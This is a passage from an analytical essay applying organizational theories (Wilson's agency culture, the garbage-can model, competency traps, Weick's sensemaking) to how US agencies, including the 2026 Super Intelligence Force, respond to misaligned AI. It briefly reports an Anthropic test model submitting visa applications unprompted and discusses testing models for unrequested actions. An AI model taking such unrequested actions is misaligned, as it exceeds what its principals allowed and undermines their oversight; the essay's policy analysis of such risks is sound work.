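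This account explains TVA better than culture does, since a 1959 law told the agency to keep its electricity rates as low as feasible, so an engineer who resisted paying for cleaner coal was obeying Congress. It explains Social Security less well, because Congress had ordered the unfamiliar work and the staff still struggled with it. It also doesn't easily explain the FBI's reluctance to take on drug enforcement, because Hoover was turning down money that Congress would probably have given him.

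Political control can also be stronger than the idea of a stubborn culture implies. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, found a good deal of cooperation among career staff under President Reagan, even though his appointees often wanted to reverse their agencies' policies. This fits Wilson's account, which blames much of the rigidity of American agencies on the political system around them, according to the Office of Justice Programs' abstract of *Bureaucracy*.

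The two explanations imply different ways to get agencies to work on misaligned AI. If agencies avoid the subject because Congress has not asked them to address it, a statute and a budget should be enough to change their behavior. If the obstacle is culture, an agency with both would still turn the work into something its staff already know how to do, unless it also changed whom it hires, how it trains them and what it promotes them for.

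### When a strong culture helps

Wilson also saw advantages in strong cultures. Staff who believe in their work need less supervision, which matters most where supervisors cannot watch them, as with rangers in remote districts, or cannot easily measure results. A strong culture also helps when a new problem resembles an old one. The Social Security staff who struggled with disability claims would have had little trouble with a new pension.

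In September 2001, FBI agents were poorly prepared to find a plot in progress but very good at investigating a crime that had already happened. Within three days of the attacks, the bureau had published the names of all 19 hijackers.

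## The garbage-can model: how existing solutions get attached to new problems

The bureaucratic politics and agency culture explanations both start with a problem, which officials then compete for or adapt to their usual work. In a third explanation, the solution often exists before the problem does. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) argued in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* that organizations always have solutions available, and that which problem each solution gets attached to depends heavily on timing. They drew the idea mainly from studies of universities and then wrote a computer program to work out its consequences.

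### Organized anarchies

The model describes what Cohen and colleagues called an *organized anarchy*, which has three features. Its preferences are problematic, meaning that its members have vague or conflicting goals and find out what they want partly by acting. Its technology is unclear, meaning that members do not fully understand how their work produces results and rely on trial and error. Its participation is fluid, meaning that people may give a decision a lot of attention one month and none the next. Almost any organization is like this some of the time, but it is more obvious in universities and public bodies.

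In such an organization, four things arrive more or less independently. *Problems* are whatever worries people inside or outside the organization. *Solutions* are products somebody already has. The computer, for example, is "an answer actively looking for a question", not just something an office discovers when its payroll gets too slow. *Participants* come and go as other demands on their time allow. *Choice opportunities* are occasions when the organization has to produce a decision, such as a contract to sign or a job to fill. Each choice opportunity is a garbage can into which participants throw the problems and solutions they have at the time.

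Suppose the technology office of the city's restaurant inspectorate has spent two years promoting an online system for publishing kitchen scores. The allergy cases reach the newspapers in the week the city council votes on the budget, and the council funds the system in response. It does so because the system is ready when the cases are in the news and a vote is due, not because anyone has fought over jurisdiction or clung to a habit.

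### How the simulation makes a decision

The program runs for 20 periods and contains ten choices, ten decision makers and 20 problems. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods. Together the decision makers have 5.5 units of energy per period. The program multiplies this by a *solution coefficient* of 0.6, which represents the quality of the available solutions. That leaves 3.3 effective units per period, or 66 over the run.

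Each problem takes 1.1 units of energy to solve under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate load and 3.3 under a heavy load. Solving all 20 therefore takes 22, 44 or 66 units, so in theory even an organization under a heavy load has just enough energy.

An *access structure* determines which problems can come up at which choices, and a *decision structure* determines which people can take part in them. Either structure can be unsegmented, with every choice open to every problem or person; hierarchical, with the most important choices open only to important problems or people; or specialized, with each problem or person having access to only one choice. Cohen and colleagues also varied whether important people had more energy than others, less, or the same amount. Combining these options with the three loads gives 81 kinds of organization, and they ran each with four different orders of arrival,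 for 324 runs.

The organization makes a decision as soon as the effective energy spent on a choice so far is at least the total energy required by the problems currently attached to it. In every period, each decision maker goes to the open choice that looks closest to a decision, and the program moves the problems by the same rule.

In the first period of a run under moderate load, with unsegmented structures and equal energy, one choice is open and two problems have arrived. Both attach to it, so it requires 2 × 2.2 = 4.4 units of energy. All ten decision makers work on it with 0.55 units each and contribute 10 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 3.3, which is too little for a decision. If everyone stays for a second period and no other problem joins, the total reaches 6.6. The organization then decides by *resolution*, meaning that the decision solves both problems, and it wastes 2.2 units.

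Suppose instead that both problems move to another choice at the start of the second period. The first choice now requires nothing, and people have already spent 3.3 units on it, so the organization decides at once and solves neither problem. This is decision by *flight*. In decision by *oversight*, a new choice opens while every problem is attached to another choice, and the organization decides quickly, before any problem reaches it.

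### How often decisions solved problems

| Load | Energy needed per problem | Decisions that solved a problem | Decisions by flight or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.1 | 55% | 45% |
| Moderate | 2.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Heavy | 3.3 | 36% | 64% |

Cohen and colleagues counted flight and oversight together, so their tables do not show how common each was. They also counted any decision that solved at least one problem as resolution, which slightly overstates how well the organizations did. On average, an organization made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its 20 problems unsolved, so an observer who counted only decisions would have thought it was working well.

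The access structure mattered about as much as the load. Under specialized access, where each problem could attach to only one choice, 58 percent of decisions solved a problem, compared with 26 percent where problems could attach to any choice. Problems under specialized access could not leave for another choice before a decision was made, but they also spent more time waiting with no choice to attach to. Among choices that came up early in organizations with a hierarchy, flight and oversight accounted for 86 percent of decisions on important ones and 54 percent on unimportant ones.

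Cohen and colleagues also used the model to predict how universities would respond to tighter budgets. In the simulated version of a large, rich university, the share of decisions that solved problems fell from 68 percent to 21 percent when money became tight, then recovered to 65 percent as budgets stayed tight. They expected magazine articles to credit university presidents with bringing peace and progress, although the recovery in the model did not depend on a president's leadership.

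### Critics and later tests

The original garbage-can paper became one of the most cited in organization theory, but few people checked whether its computer program did what the text described. In *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001), the political scientists Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts concluded that it did not. The text describes independent streams that meet by chance, but the three found that in the program, decision makers and problems tend to move together from one choice to the next. A single number represents solutions, so they are not a stream. When problems leave a choice, the decision makers usually leave with them, so the organization makes a decision with nobody present. Bendor, Moe and Shotts also objected that the theory's decision makers seem to have no interest in what they decide.

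Johan Olsen, one of the model's inventors, replied that the block movement was deliberate. The program was meant to capture how members of real organizations often feel that they keep facing the same problems in meeting after meeting. This defense is weak because the 1972 paper presented that pattern as a finding, even though the program was written to produce it.

Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, accepted most of the criticism and rebuilt the model to match the text. In their version, participants, opportunities, solutions and problems are separate objects that move at random over a grid. A decision by oversight occurs when a participant, an opportunity and a solution meet on a square that has no problem on it. A decision by resolution also requires a problem on the square and enough ability among the participants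 to solve it.

The new program reproduced five of the eight original findings, including the three that matter most here: most decisions solved no problems, many problems stayed unsolved for a long time, and important choices solved fewer problems than unimportant ones. It did not reproduce the finding that important problems get solved first. Participants also kept meeting the same problems, although nothing in the program forced them to. About 63 percent of their encounters with problems were repeats, compared with about 15 percent of their encounters with solutions.

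Some of this agreement is less impressive than it looks. Fioretti and Lomi point out that oversight is the most common outcome in the rebuilt model largely because three wandering objects meet on a square more often than four do. Real officials do not move at random, and a meeting about a break-in is likely to include someone who wants to discuss it.

In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012) replaced the simulated decision makers with people. Sixteen groups of four, some in Denmark and some in Italy, each faced eight choices and 16 problems over ten periods, and played the same sequence ten times. Each period, the players saw how much energy each open choice still needed, and each picked one to work on without knowing what the others would pick. The more problems a group solved, the better its members' chance of a cash prize. The researchers compared the groups with two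 simulations of the same task, one using the 1972 rule and one in which the decision makers chose at random.

| Average per run | People | 1972 rule | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 16 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Decisions made, of 8 | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Decisions by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |

People did almost as badly as the model predicted, and they did not improve over ten rounds. They went to the choice closest to completion 57 percent of the time, as the 1972 rule assumes, and to the choice furthest from completion 34 percent of the time. The random players solved twice as many problems, so the task itself did not force the groups to do badly. In further simulations, groups solved more problems when more of their members always took on the hardest choice, which suggests that the preference for nearly finished work was one cause of the poor results.

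The experiment supports the model's account of how people spend their effort, but it left out most of the features of an organized anarchy. The players had one clear goal, the same four people took part throughout, and everyone knew how to solve a problem. None of the three tests provides much evidence about how existing solutions get attached to problems. The 1972 program treated solutions as a constant, and the laboratory task gave them no separate role. In the rebuilt model, any solution can serve any problem, and solutions differ only in how well they work. The evidence for that part of the theory comes from studies of real decisions.

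### Kingdon's policy windows

The best known of these studies is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the US federal government takes up some subjects and ignores others. Over four years, Kingdon repeatedly interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transportation, and he adapted the garbage-can model to what they described.

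Kingdon's version has three streams. In the problem stream, a statistic, a disaster or a complaint persuades officials that some condition is a problem they ought to do something about. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups circulate proposals for years, and the ones that survive look workable, affordable and acceptable to the people in power. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the national mood. Occasionally a crisis or a new president, for example, opens a *policy window*, which usually closes soon. People whom Kingdon called *policy entrepreneurs* use that time to attach a proposal they already favor to the problem of the moment.

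Federal support for urban mass transit shows how this works. Its advocates first presented it as a cure for traffic congestion, then as a way to reduce air pollution when the environment became a national concern, and then as a way to save energy after the oil shortages of the 1970s. They proposed much the same buses and trains each time.

Kingdon's theory is sharper than the 1972 model because chance plays a smaller part. He expected the winning proposal to be one that specialists had already worked out in detail and that suited the politics of the day, and both conditions can be checked before a window opens. An unfinished proposal is likely to miss its window, however well it would fit the problem. The theory's weak point is its assumption that the streams are independent. People who favor a solution often spend years drawing attention to the problem it would solve, so the problem and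 the solution may arrive together because somebody planned it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Parts of the American response to the AI incidents of 2026 predated the July break-in at Hugging Face. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order issued in June, had set up a clearinghouse to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to find software flaws and distribute patches. It also told the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, to bring in more cybersecurity specialists. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* described an accompanying voluntary framework for AI developers. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, would use a secret benchmark to decide which new models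 counted as frontier models. The NSA shared responsibility for the clearinghouse and the framework with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies and local governments defend their networks.

On September 29, the White House presented another executive order and an accord that the heads of AI companies had signed. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is voluntary, and President Trump has called it "morally binding". The order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The new term does not imply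 that the systems surpass people at everything.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

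They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump gave the force two jobs, coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests, and said it would consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organizations. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the appointment put the head of the intelligence agencies in charge of broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

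The force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering three areas:

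- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning technology with both civilian and harmful uses
- model control and accountability

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that participants in the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or failure to take responsibility. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

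CISA had no visible part in any of this. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) pointed out its absence the day after the announcement. Four weeks later the agency was still absent, and experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without it. In November the Justice Department formed its own task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

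### Timing or deliberate design?

In responding to AI systems that act without instruction, the White House had the accord on September 29 and the leaders on October 4, and it commissioned the study of the risks on October 15. A government designing such a response would presumably work in nearly the reverse order, studying the risk first, then choosing its instruments, and then deciding who should run them. The garbage-can model easily explains the White House's sequence, since in that model a solution can exist before anyone defines a problem.

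A government in a hurry might sensibly start with a voluntary pledge, which is quick to obtain and easy to revise. But haste does not explain the form of this pledge, since the administration already had a voluntary framework for AI developers in June, before the break-in. In Kingdon's terms, cooperation with companies was a worked-out proposal that suited the people in power, and the July incident helped open the policy window. Mandatory testing for uninstructed actions suited them much less, and the science behind it was less mature.

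The model also fits what happened to CISA. In June the agency helped run the government's main AI security program, but by October it was absent from a body whose first area of study was cybersecurity. The subject was still within CISA's expertise, so a designer matching offices to subjects would have kept the agency. Fluid participation, in which the people present change from one occasion to the next, describes what happened better, but it doesn't explain why CISA dropped out and another agency did not. Theories of bureaucratic politics at least give an investigator something to look for, such as a rival or a quarrel.

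The choice of the four leaders looks more deliberate. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Trump could well have picked them because he wanted trusted people with business experience to deal with AI companies. Kupor's office would also be useful for hiring experts, as it was in the June order. None of the four is from the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That would be odd only if the force's main purpose were to understand how AI systems behave, and Trump's announcement put American leadership first.

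The White House was only partly an organized anarchy. Its technology was unclear, because nobody knows how to reliably prevent misaligned behavior, and CISA's participation was fluid. But its preferences were fairly steady, favoring cooperation over regulation in June, September and October. A president with firm preferences narrows the set of solutions that can be chosen, and within that set, timing and availability matter more to the outcome. This is closer to Kingdon's version of the model than to the 1972 program.

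The force's report will test the garbage-can explanation better than anything the force has done so far, because the prediction can be made before the result is known. The three areas differ in how close they are to a decision. Cybersecurity already has a clearinghouse, a hiring program and a working vocabulary for reporting incidents as breaches and hacks, while model control, the area that would cover misalignment, has no agreed remedy. If officials with a 120-day deadline behave like the players in Denmark and Italy, most of them will work on what is nearly finished. The force would then announce measures on cybersecurity and perhaps biosecurity by February, and refer model control to a further study or another body, which would be decision by flight. If the force instead recommends that developers test for actions nobody requested, and names an office with the staff and authority to check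 the results, the garbage-can explanation will be wrong on the point that matters most for misaligned AI.

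## Competency traps: why skill with an old tool blocks a better one

In the garbage-can model, an organization uses an existing solution because it happens to be at hand when a decision is due. People also favor solutions they have practiced. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this the *law of the instrument* and gave the example of a small boy with a hammer, who will find that everything "needs pounding". He applied it to scientists, who tend to frame problems to require exactly the techniques they are good at. Two years later the psychologist Abraham Maslow gave the idea its better-known form, that people whose only tool is a hammer are tempted to treat everything as a nail.

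In Maslow's version, the hammer owner has no other tool, which is roughly the position of an agency whose statute grants it a single power. In Kaplan's version, the scientist could learn another technique but has already described the problem in a way that makes other techniques seem irrelevant. An agency in that position might have the money and legal authority to do something new and still see no reason to.

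### Practice with one method hides another

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins tested something close to Kaplan's law. Participants had to measure out a set amount of water using three unmarked jars. In one problem, which Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reproduces, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. Luchins gave participants several problems in a row that this method solved.

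The next problem had jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18. The practiced method still works, since 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but filling the 15-unit and 3-unit jars and adding them is much easier. People who had not done the practice problems saw this at once. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that among college freshmen who had done them, 77 percent of the solutions to the first two problems of this kind used the long method. Luchins called the effect *Einstellung*, a German word for an attitude or setting.

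Luchins thought that the amount of practice made no difference after the first problem, but published no systematic evidence. In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested this by giving 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Each student then faced two problems that either method would solve, one that only the short method would solve, and two more that either would solve.

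| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that required it | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

With practice, the students got better at the long method but became less likely to notice the short one. Those who did 40 practice problems averaged 18 seconds on the last one, while those who did only one averaged 32 seconds. After 40 problems, more than half the students failed a problem that takes a single subtraction. When the long method failed outright, most students with five practice problems switched to the short one, but most of those with 40 went back to the long one as soon as it worked again. The five groups that practiced had only 60 students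 in total, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline is large.

Telling people to look harder helps only sometimes. More than half of Luchins's participants found the easy solution after he told them "Don't be blind". But Abraham and Edith Luchins wrote in 1950 that their attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had mostly failed (abstract reproduced by Psychology Software Tools). A chess experiment described in Ellis and Reingold's *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (2014) suggests why. Expert players studied a position that contained a familiar checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. After finding the familiar checkmate, they said they were searching for a faster one, but an eye tracker showed that they still looked more at the squares involved in the familiar one. Officials who sincerely review their options may likewise keep examining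 the parts of a problem that their usual method deals with.

Pressure makes the effect stronger. When Luchins gave 98 schoolchildren the problems as a timed test that would count toward their grades, only three (about 3 percent) solved the one that required the short method, compared with about 42 percent without the pressure.

Shulman raised a fair objection to the water-jar task. Someone who has learned the long method can finish in seconds, so looking for a shorter one may save no time. Shulman had also run an experiment with rats in which the long way took real effort. Ten hungry rats first learned to take a short path to food. Shulman then used a harness to make each one take a long zigzag path about fifty times. After the harness came off, they took the long path much more often than they had before.

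### How skill raises results and results invite more use

Luchins's participants overlooked an easier method, but an organization can get stuck with an inferior method even if nobody overlooks anything, as Levitt and March (1988) explained in *Organizational Learning*. An organization learns which procedures to use while also learning to use them well. An office that adopts one software package gets faster at it, so when it later compares packages, it is partly comparing its own experience with each. Good results lead it to use the familiar package more, which makes it more skilled and improves the results again. This specialization is useful if the familiar package is the best one, but if another is better, the office has fallen into a *competency trap*, because it never gets enough practice with the better package to make switching worthwhile.

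Practice can greatly reduce the labor a task takes. Studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and the Second World War found that the labor needed to build the *n*th airframe was approximately C₁ × *n*⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the labor needed for the first and *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the labor per airframe by about a fifth, and the thousandth airframe takes only 11 percent as much labor as the first. Suppose the factory is then offered a method that needs half as much labor as the old one at every stage of practice. Its first airframe under the new method would take more than four times as much labor as it now uses, and it would have to build about 115 before the new method matched the old one's current efficiency.

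March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, describes this more generally. *Exploitation* means using and refining an organization's existing methods, and *exploration* means searching for alternatives and experimenting with them. The benefits of exploration are less certain, arrive later, and often go to a different part of the organization from the one that did the work. An organization that learns from its results will therefore tend to improve at exploitation faster than at exploration.

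March also simulated how an organization and its members learn from each other. The simulated world has 30 features, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about these features, and a shared code of the organization's official beliefs starts empty. Each period, people adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code shifts toward the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Eventually everyone agrees, whether or not they are right. The final beliefs were most accurate when people adopted the code slowly and the code changed quickly to match the best-informed people. People who conform early no longer hold the different beliefs that would correct the code. This fits Kaufman's warning about like-minded forest rangers.

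### Seven years with a new tool

Suppose the imaginary restaurant inspectorate has enough staff to inspect kitchens or to test delivery apps, but not both. Inspecting kitchens prevents 900 illnesses a year, and more practice will not improve on that. Testing apps prevents 600 in the first year and 150 more with each further year of use, up to 1,500 a year.

| Year of use | New tool | Old tool | Difference | Running total |
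|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 9 | +1.5 | −3 |
| 5 | 12 | 9 | +3 | 0 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 9 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| 7 | 15 | 9 | +6 | +10.5 |

An inspectorate that picks whichever tool gives the better result now will choose kitchen inspections every year, because 9 is more than 6, and it will never get the practice that would make app testing the better choice. An inspectorate that switches to app testing initially falls behind by 450 illnesses prevented. It breaks even after five years, and from the seventh year it prevents 600 more illnesses annually than it would have with kitchen inspections. The inspectorate that never switches is right that app testing would yield 6 next year, but it overlooks that this figure partly reflects its own inexperience. Kitchen inspections might have yielded only 3 when they were new.

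A new tool breaks even after 1 + 2*d*/*g* uses, where *d* is its initial shortfall and *g* is the gain from each use, as long as it has not reached its limit by then. The inspectorate would therefore break even after 1 + 6/1.5 = 5 uses. It would need only three if each use added 3, but 13 if each added 0.5. Levitt and March noted that fast learning within a new routine reduces the risk of a trap, while fast learning about which routine to use increases it. An inspectorate that quickly moves its staff to whichever tool did best last year would give up on app testing after one year, while a slower one might still be using it in the fourth, when it overtakes inspections.

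A director who leaves after three years takes the full loss of 4.5, and the gains go to a successor. Trying the new tool in one district out of ten would cut the loss to 0.45, but only that district's staff would gain the skill.

### How one bad result ends learning

In the table, the new tool improves on schedule, but real results also depend on luck. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March explained resistance to change by how learners collect information, whereas people often attribute it to timid staff or a cautious culture. Learners get new evidence only about the options they keep using. A learner who repeats what seems to work and avoids what does not will therefore correct overestimates but not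 underestimates, as Denrell later summarized it in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*.

Suppose 100 agencies have an old tool that reliably yields 9 a year. A new tool is equally likely to yield 7 or 13 in any year, so it averages 10. Each agency tries the new tool for a year. About 50 get 7 and go back to the old tool. The other 50 get 13 and continue long enough to learn that the true average is 10. In a survey of all 100 agencies, the average estimate of the new tool would then be 8.5, below the old tool's 9. Although every agency reported its experience honestly, the survey would lead a cautious newcomer to choose the worse tool.

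Denrell extended the argument to learners who use a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. An agency that keeps a disappointing program running with two employees will collect evidence too slowly to learn soon that it misjudged the program.

Competency traps offer an alternative to Wilson's explanation of why agencies avoid unfamiliar work. To an outsider, an agency that tried a task once, did it badly and stayed away would look much like an agency whose culture had rejected it. In the joint FBI and DEA task forces of the late 1970s, for example, the two less successful teams may have been incompatible or may have needed more practice.

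### Why an agency may not notice its loss

A company that sticks with an inferior tool can lose customers to a competitor that uses a better one, and its managers cannot easily ignore the loss when it shows up in the accounts. But competition does not always break the trap. Levitt and March's examples of arrangements that such traps may have preserved include the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline car engine, both of which survived in competitive markets. They also thought an old routine was unlikely to last if a new one had much greater potential.

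No rival inspectorate can take over a city's restaurant inspections, so a public agency usually faces weaker checks on its methods, such as comparison with a neighboring city that uses another method, a lawsuit or a critical audit. A legislature can transfer the work, but it first has to notice that something is wrong.

The agency's own measures may also fail to show the loss. If the inspectorate counts only the illnesses it traces to dirty kitchens, app testing scores zero in both its first year and its seventh. Switching would appear to cut the agency's results from 9 to zero, and no report would show the illnesses that switching could have prevented. Bank supervisors have a similar problem when they judge banks with a model that leaves out an important risk.

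Targets can make a competency trap harder to escape. Levitt and March observed that organizations typically base their targets on their own past results, and distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. An inspectorate with a target of 9 therefore succeeds every year with its old tool, while a first-year result of 6 with a new tool counts as a failure. According to March, theories of limited rationality usually assume that people search less for alternatives when their best known option exceeds the target, and more when it falls short. An agency in a competency trap may meet its target every year, and so have little reason to look for a better tool.

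The evidence is stronger for some steps of this argument than for others. Learning curves fit production costs reasonably well across many products, firms and countries, although the rate of learning varies widely. March's findings on organizational codes come from a simulation, and Luchins and his successors studied individuals solving puzzles. Applying these findings to government is largely an inference. TVA's tall smokestacks and the FBI's neglect of counterterrorism are consistent with the trap, but neither case shows what the alternative would have achieved after several years of practice. Both cases are also well known because the agencies stuck to familiar work, so they cannot show how often agencies do so.

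A stronger test would follow a group of agencies with the same job, such as state food-safety departments, for a decade or so. Researchers would have to include some that switched tools and some that did not, and judge all of them by a measure that neither tool was designed to improve. They could then compare the early losses with the later gains directly.

### When the old tool is the right choice

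An agency deciding whether to try a new tool does not know how good it will become. Suppose the inspectorate cannot tell whether app testing will improve to 15 or stay at 6, and would need three years to find out. If the tool fails, the inspectorate loses 3 a year for three years, or 9, and goes back to inspections. If it succeeds, the inspectorate is 28.5 ahead after ten years. Over a decade, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than 24 percent, the point where 28.5*p* equals 9(1 − *p*). If only one new problem in ten needs a new tool, an agency that tried one every time would lose 5.25 per problem on average. A one-year trial would lose only 3, but the agency would learn nothing from it, because the first-year result is 6 either way.

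Most new problems probably resemble old ones, so it makes sense for an agency to start with what it knows. Binz and Schulz (2022) defended Luchins's participants on similar grounds in *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect*. They reanalyzed his data and showed that a model of people making the best use of limited time could reproduce all the effects he observed, including that of time pressure. On this reading, someone who reuses a method that has just worked several times is saving mental effort rather than failing to think.

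Familiarity can help and hinder in the same task. Ellis and Reingold asked 60 students to make a five-letter word by combining three letters in the middle of a screen with two of the three letters around them. When the middle letters already spelled a word, students took them in faster but found it harder to combine them with the others, and needed about two seconds longer on average to find the answer. March warned that organizations that only explore end up with "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence".

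An agency can also use a familiar tool immediately, which matters in an emergency. When OpenAI's security staff revoked exposed credentials in early July, they closed a real security gap faster than an experimental test of the models' behavior could have. An agency that responds to an AI break-in with security measures in the first weeks is therefore not necessarily in a competency trap.

The trap is more likely to appear a year or two later, when an agency might have a well-practiced program for fixing software flaws and a small, new one that tests AI models for actions nobody requested. The new program will probably have found little or raised false alarms, and an official who compares the two by the number of flaws closed will cut it. Cutting it would be reasonable if the testers could not improve. To find out, the agency would have to keep them working for several more years and judge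 them by how well they predict what a model later does.

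## How organizations interpret warning signs as normal

An agency in a competency trap has already decided what its problem is and is choosing a tool for it. Before that, its staff have to decide what kind of event they are looking at, a process the organizational psychologist Karl Weick called *sensemaking*. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) distinguishes sensemaking, in which people do not yet know what the question is, from decision making, in which they look for the answer to a clear question.

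People notice a cue, such as smoke or an alarm, match it to a category they already know, and act as that category requires. Their action changes what everyone sees next and often produces evidence that the category was right. Weick called this last step *enactment*. In the imaginary restaurant inspectorate, an inspector files an allergic reaction as a food-safety violation and so goes to the kitchen. The inspector finds a warm refrigerator there, as one might in many kitchens, and this seems to confirm the label.

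### The Mann Gulch fire

On August 5, 1949, fifteen smokejumpers parachuted in near a fire in Mann Gulch, Montana. The temperature was 97 degrees Fahrenheit, and the Forest Service rated the fire danger at 74 out of 100. But spotters on the plane had judged this a "10:00 fire", one that a crew could surround by ten o'clock the next morning, and the men ate supper before setting out to fight it.

The foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead with a ranger and came back worried that the thick forest could become a death trap. He sent the crew across the gulch and toward the river, and he and the ranger ate a quick meal before following. According to Weick, the crew wondered how serious the fire could be if Dodge had time for supper. One man was taking photographs, which also reassured the others, although the flames on the opposite slope looked intense. The crew took behavior that suited a 10:00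 fire as evidence that they were facing one.

At 5:40 p.m. Dodge rejoined the crew and saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was burning 200 yards ahead of them. He turned the men uphill and told them to drop their tools. He lit a second fire in the grass in front of them and ordered them to lie down in its ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. The order made no sense to men who had not seen the fire cross, and none of them obeyed. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped through a crevice in the ridge. The other thirteen men died at 5:56, according to the official account.

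Weick's evidence came from Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*. Maclean interviewed the two surviving crewmen almost thirty years later, after Dodge had died, and took them back to the gulch. They remembered the minutes before they reached safety less accurately than what followed. Any account of how the dead men interpreted Dodge's supper is therefore partly a reconstruction. *Error and Blame, part 1*, a 2015 blog post, raises the concern that a large body of research and advice depends on Weick having read this case correctly. Weick also attributed the deaths partly to the crew's roles collapsing, since men without tools or a trusted leader no longer acted as a crew. Mann Gulch is a clear example of how a first interpretation can persist, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

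### Challenger and the damaged O-rings

Unlike the crew at Mann Gulch, who had less than two hours and no working radio, NASA had years of data and held a formal review before every space shuttle flight. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each booster consisted of stacked segments, with two rubber O-rings behind a layer of protective putty sealing each joint.

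The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, came to accept damage to these rings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a sequence that they repeated for years:

1. A test or flight produced a signal of danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledged it.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
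5. The shuttle flew, and the damage they had accepted became the baseline for the next review.

Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated in 1986, documented the main signals.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened when it should have closed | Thiokol expected no significant problem, but NASA engineers objected |
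| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring it should never have touched | The review before the next flight did not mention it |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged rings in both boosters | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas passed the first ring and heat reached the second | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
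| April 1985 | At a nozzle joint, the first ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas eroded the second | NASA blamed a weak leak test and raised the test pressure |

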